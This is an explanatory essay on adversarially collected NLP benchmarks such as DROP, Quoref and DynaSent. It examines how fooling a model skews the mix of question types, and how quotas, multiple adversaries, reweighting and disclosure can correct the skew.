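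*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the *Build It Break It* contest, in which teams of breakers made small changes to given sentences, hoping that a system would get only one of the two versions right. For example, a breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", because a simple system could treat "mad" as negative. In a second task, which asked who did what to whom in a sentence, breakers could change the sentence but not the question. That rule keeps the mix of question types fixed, although selecting only the questions that worked could still change it. A reading-comprehension benchmark could use the same rule by having people edit the passages but not the questions.

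The contest can't show whether editing sentences works better than writing them from scratch, because no team wrote from scratch. The organizers found that some breakers had changed sentences more than intended and that some labels were doubtful. They also considered letting future teams write from scratch to cover a wider range of linguistic phenomena.

*DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for judging whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral, provides the closest comparison. In small pilot rounds, workers tried to fool a model either by editing a sentence from a Yelp review or by writing one from scratch. The edited sentences were longer, had a wider vocabulary and looked more like ordinary reviews. When writing from scratch, individual workers found tricks and repeated them. In dozens of sentences, they attributed an opinion to other people and then denied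 it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong".

The length and vocabulary may come from the reviews, so the repeated tricks are the more relevant finding. But Potts and colleagues don't give counts of these tricks for both conditions or report assigning workers at random. Many workers also rewrote most of the sentence they received. A worker who can completely rewrite a date question can turn it into a numerical one, so the instructions would have to require workers to keep the question type.

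Kaushik and colleagues also hoped that editing would make adversarial collection cheaper, but evidence from a task without an adversary is discouraging. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had professional annotators write statements that followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators took three to four minutes per text, whether they wrote from scratch or edited existing sentences. Editing weakened a known giveaway, the link between negative words and contradictions, but models trained on the edited statements did no better on other language tasks than models trained on statements written from scratch.

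### Fixing the types in advance

Telling people which types of questions to write controls the mix more directly. DROP and Quoref partly did this, while also requiring that a model fail to answer the questions.

In *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed workers examples from five categories (addition or subtraction, minimum or maximum, counting, selection, and comparison) but didn't fix the share of each. In a sample of 350 questions, 28.8% required subtraction and only 11.7% addition, although the instructions put the two in one category. Workers could also answer with dates, but only 1.5% of answers were dates, while 66.1% were numbers. The adversary may have contributed to this, but Dua and colleagues had also looked for passages with many numbers. So a list of question types can keep out most other types without controlling how often workers write each type on the list.

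*Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) limited workers to one type of question. They had to find expressions in a passage that refer to the same thing, such as a name and "she", and write a question that depends on the connection. The adversary, a version of BERT, was not especially good at this skill but could follow obvious cues in the wording, so it mainly discouraged questions that could be answered from those cues. In a sample of 100 questions, 78 required working out a reference. One of the others asked which city was bombed, but Bristol was the only city the passage mentioned.

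Telling people what type of question to write doesn't remove the shortcuts within that type. When BERT was trained on Quoref, 51% of its correct answers were the first or most frequently mentioned entity in the passage. Among the questions it got wrong, only 12% had such an entity as the right answer. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) concludes that high scores on Quoref don't necessarily show skill at coreference reasoning. Leading Quoref models did considerably worse on a sample of questions that an annotator wrote using the paper's new method.

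Neither project set quotas. In the earlier invented example, the model misses 10% of date questions and 40% of numerical ones. Suppose a benchmark needs 80 date questions and 20 numerical ones that fool the model. The quota has to apply to the questions that are kept, which takes 800 date attempts and 50 numerical ones, or 850 in all. If it applied to the questions people write, 80 date attempts and 20 numerical ones would leave only eight of each. Without a quota, getting 100 successes would take 625 attempts if writers kept to the 80/20 mix, and about 455 if they had moved to a 60/40 mix. The quota requires 36% to 87% more attempts than that.

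Pay would have to change too, or writers would earn less for date questions. Under the bonus scheme in the randomized study, they would earn an average of 16.5 cents for a date question and 21 cents for a numerical one. Raising the bonus for a successful date question from 15 to 60 cents would bring both averages to 21 cents. This assumes that both types take equally long to write and that a pilot has estimated the fooling rates well. Someone also has to label each question as it comes in, which is easy if the labels are question words but hard if they are kinds of reasoning.

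Quotas on kept questions affect both the writing shift and the selection effect, but only between question types. Within a type, such as date questions, writers can still move towards the questions that the model gets wrong.

### Several adversaries, or less feedback

Using several adversary models reduces dependence on any one of them, but the effect on question types depends on the rule for accepting questions. Suppose people write 80% date questions and 20% numerical questions, and three models each have the fooling rates above, with independent errors.

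| Rule for keeping a question | Date questions kept | Numerical questions kept | Numerical share of kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, drawn at random, must fail | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| At least one of three must fail | 27.1% | 78.4% | 42% |
| All three must fail | 0.1% | 6.4% | 94% |

Real models share many errors, which makes the rules more alike. Even so, requiring every model to fail can greatly strengthen the selection effect. Drawing one model at random avoids this extra selection and still spreads the disadvantage over all three models.

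Adding more models for people to fool can't bring back a type of question that all the models handle well. People asked for dates less often whether they were trying to fool BiDAF, BERT, RoBERTa or ELECTRA, so a project that used all four would probably have seen the same decrease. Ettinger and colleagues also found that a successful pair of examples in the *Build It Break It* contest usually broke several systems.

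Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of adversaries when filtering existing questions, but they haven't tested this. They expect it to reduce the penalty for any one model and perhaps make rankings more stable, but to require much more computing. It wouldn't reduce the excess of questions that people disagree about, because filtering with each adversary they tried kept a disproportionate share of such questions.

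Hiding the model's answers from writers affects only the writing shift. Writers can't learn which questions fool the model, though they may still write the kinds they believe are hard for computers. They also can't try again when a question fails, so fewer questions succeed. Researchers could still reward writers for fooling the model by paying all bonuses in one sum at the end, which would reveal little about which types of question had earned them.

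Another option is to reward variety. Bowman and Dahl point to OCNLI, an inference dataset whose makers offered writers bonuses for avoiding overused words and constructions. This improved the data without restricting writers much. But varied wording doesn't guarantee varied question types, since a writer can avoid "how many" by asking for "the number of".

Bowman and colleagues tried a stricter constraint, in which each statement had to fit one text but not a similar one. This also reduced giveaway words. But annotators skipped about 10% of the prompts, compared with 2.5% in one of the editing tasks, and each prompt produced two statements instead of three.

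### Suggestions from a program

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues gave some workers a program that suggested questions, which the workers could accept, edit or ignore. In some groups, the program first offered the questions that a question-answering model had done worst on. The table compares these groups with the two without suggestions.

| What workers had | Seconds per question (median) | Checked fooling rate | Minutes per checked success |
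|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary, no suggestions | 57.2 | 0.63% | 192 |
| Adversary and bonus, no suggestions | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 |
| Difficult suggestions, no adversary or bonus | 55.6 | 4.02% | 29 |
| Adversary, bonus and difficult suggestions | 62.6 | 4.66% | 29 |
| The same, plus suggested answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 |

The program had learned from SQuAD how to write questions, except in the last row, where it had learned from the questions in *Beat the AI*.

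In a study by Bartolo and colleagues, some workers received difficult suggestions from a program but did not write against a model. Their questions fooled the model more than twice as often as those of workers who were paid to fool it and had no suggestions. So a bonus isn't the only way to get hard questions. But the program had already selected questions that a model failed, so the selection effect moved to an earlier stage. The study measured speed, fooling rates and value for training, which don't show the mix of question types.

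One result is weak evidence that suggestions narrow the range of questions. The researchers trained 15 models, each on data from a different group that had both an adversary and suggestions. All 15 scored lower on the varied MRQA datasets than the model trained on unassisted adversarial questions. But they were all compared with that one model, which may have scored well by chance.

The program's training data also mattered. The best score on SQuAD came from a group whose program had learned from SQuAD, and the best scores on the hardest questions from *Beat the AI* came from a group whose program had learned from that project. Researchers might therefore control the mix of questions through the program, for instance by having it suggest a date as the answer 80% of the time. Workers in the study could change the suggested answers, so this would work only if they mostly accepted them.

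### Keeping failed attempts and adding standard questions

A benchmark that keeps the questions its adversary answered correctly has no selection effect, but it is easier. With a fooling rate of 22%, the adversary scores 78% instead of zero, and the benchmark needs more questions to separate strong models.

Keeping failed attempts to fool a model in the dataset isn't enough to prevent this shift if the test leaves them out. Potts and colleagues kept these attempts, which were about 81% of the total, but they chose the test sentences so that their model did no better than guessing. The test is therefore still selected against that model.

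Adding standard questions dilutes the writing shift and the selection effect without removing either. If half of a test comes from a standard set that is 20% numerical, and half from the kept questions in the earlier example, which are 73% numerical, the test is 46% numerical. Separate scores for the two sources are more useful than an average, which depends on how many questions the researchers took from each. Reporting accuracy by question type avoids the same problem and lets readers look up the types they care about.

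### Reweighting to the target distribution

Anyone who knows the accuracy for each question type can recalculate the score for a different mix of types. Each question of type *t* gets the weight *w(t)*/*k(t)*, where *w(t)* is that type's share of the target distribution and *k(t)* is its share of the kept questions. In the example, the writers had adapted, and 60 date questions and 160 numerical ones fooled the model.

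| | Date | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Kept questions | 60 | 160 |
| Share of kept questions | 27% | 73% |
| Target share | 80% | 20% |
| Weight of each question | 2.93 | 0.275 |
| Effect of one answer on the score | 1.33 points | 0.125 points |

Model A from the earlier example led model B by 59.5 to 53.6 on the kept mix. After reweighting, B leads again, by 80.0 to 78.0.

But 60 date questions now carry 80% of the weight. Two more correct date answers would put A ahead. The margin of error for A's score is about 7 points, compared with about 5 for a same-sized test with the right mix from the start.

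Reweighting can also magnify the effect of wrong answer keys. Suppose 3% of all attempts have a wrong key, and all of these fool the model. The writers made 600 date attempts, so 18 of the 60 kept date questions (30%) have wrong keys, compared with 12 of the 160 numerical questions (7.5%). Unless human checkers remove them first, questions with wrong keys make up 14% of the unweighted test but about a quarter of the reweighted score.

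If the adversary answers every question of some type correctly, the benchmark contains no questions of that type, and reweighting the remaining questions cannot restore them.

Reweighting the question types also doesn't undo the selection within each type. The adversary missed all 220 kept questions, so it scores zero however the types are weighted, although it would answer 84% of questions in the target mix correctly. A and B would reach 78.0 and 80.0 only if the kept questions of each type were no harder for them than other questions of that type.

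Researchers can fix this last problem if they kept the failed attempts, which here are the 540 date questions and 240 numerical questions that the adversary answered correctly. They could add a random tenth of each type, 54 and 24, to the test and count each added question ten times. The test would then represent everything people wrote, and weighting by type would only have to move the mix of date and numerical questions from 60/40 to 80/20. The adversary's expected score would be 84% again. The researchers would have to check 78 more questions, and the large weights would add some noise. This method still can't undo changes in what people chose to ask within a type.

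### Hard benchmarks without an adversary

Standard collection avoids the writing shift, the selection effect and the dependence on one adversary, because there is no model to fool. The benchmark must instead rely on size and careful checking to separate strong models. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, even if writing an example takes only a minute and each label 45 seconds. Almost 90% of that would go to labels. Size is a serious expense mainly when models are nearly perfect. Bowman and Dahl think a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, and at the same rates 10,000 would cost about $21,000.

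Experts can make a standard question set harder by reviewing it and adding questions where they see gaps. The mix of question types would then follow a plan that others can read and criticize. Bowman and Dahl find this use of experts promising, though they say it is still unclear how best to combine experts with crowdworkers.

They also suggest using an ordinary benchmark for frequent testing and holding their adversarial competitions only occasionally. A writing shift matters less in these competitions, because each model faces its own questions. For a fair comparison, organizers should assign writers to models at random and give them equal time. They would need about 1,100 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 20% fooling rate from a 25% one, or more if each writer makes many attempts. They would also have to pay for new attempts whenever a new model appears.

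*Build It Break It* was an early contest of this kind, and its results depended on the scoring rule. A pair broke a system only if the system got one version right and the other wrong, so a system that got both wrong looked robust. Between 24.4% and 28.6% of the pairs broke each of the six sentiment systems. The system with the best average F1 came fourth when Ettinger and colleagues ranked the systems by how few pairs broke them. All the systems faced the same pairs, so the contest didn't measure how much work it took to fool each one.

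### What a benchmark paper should disclose

Readers can judge how far a benchmark has shifted only if its makers publish some facts about the collection:

- **The adversary and its version**, including its training data. Developers can then see whether their own model is related to it. Phang and colleagues also advise testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary's own score as a measure of difficulty.
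- **The acceptance rule**, including the scoring threshold, how many models had to fail, and whether writers could submit a question that fooled none.
- **Pay**, including what a failed attempt earned and how long a typical question took. These figures show how strong the reason to change types was.
- **The number of attempts**, for each type and each writer, with retries counted. A total alone can't show which types the model filtered out, or whether a few people wrote most of the questions.
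- **Question types before and after selection**, with the labeling method and the sample size. For DROP, such counts would help show whether dates were rare because workers seldom asked for them or because BiDAF answered those questions correctly.

Kaushik and colleagues come close to this standard. They could compare question types before and after selection only because they had saved the questions the models got right.
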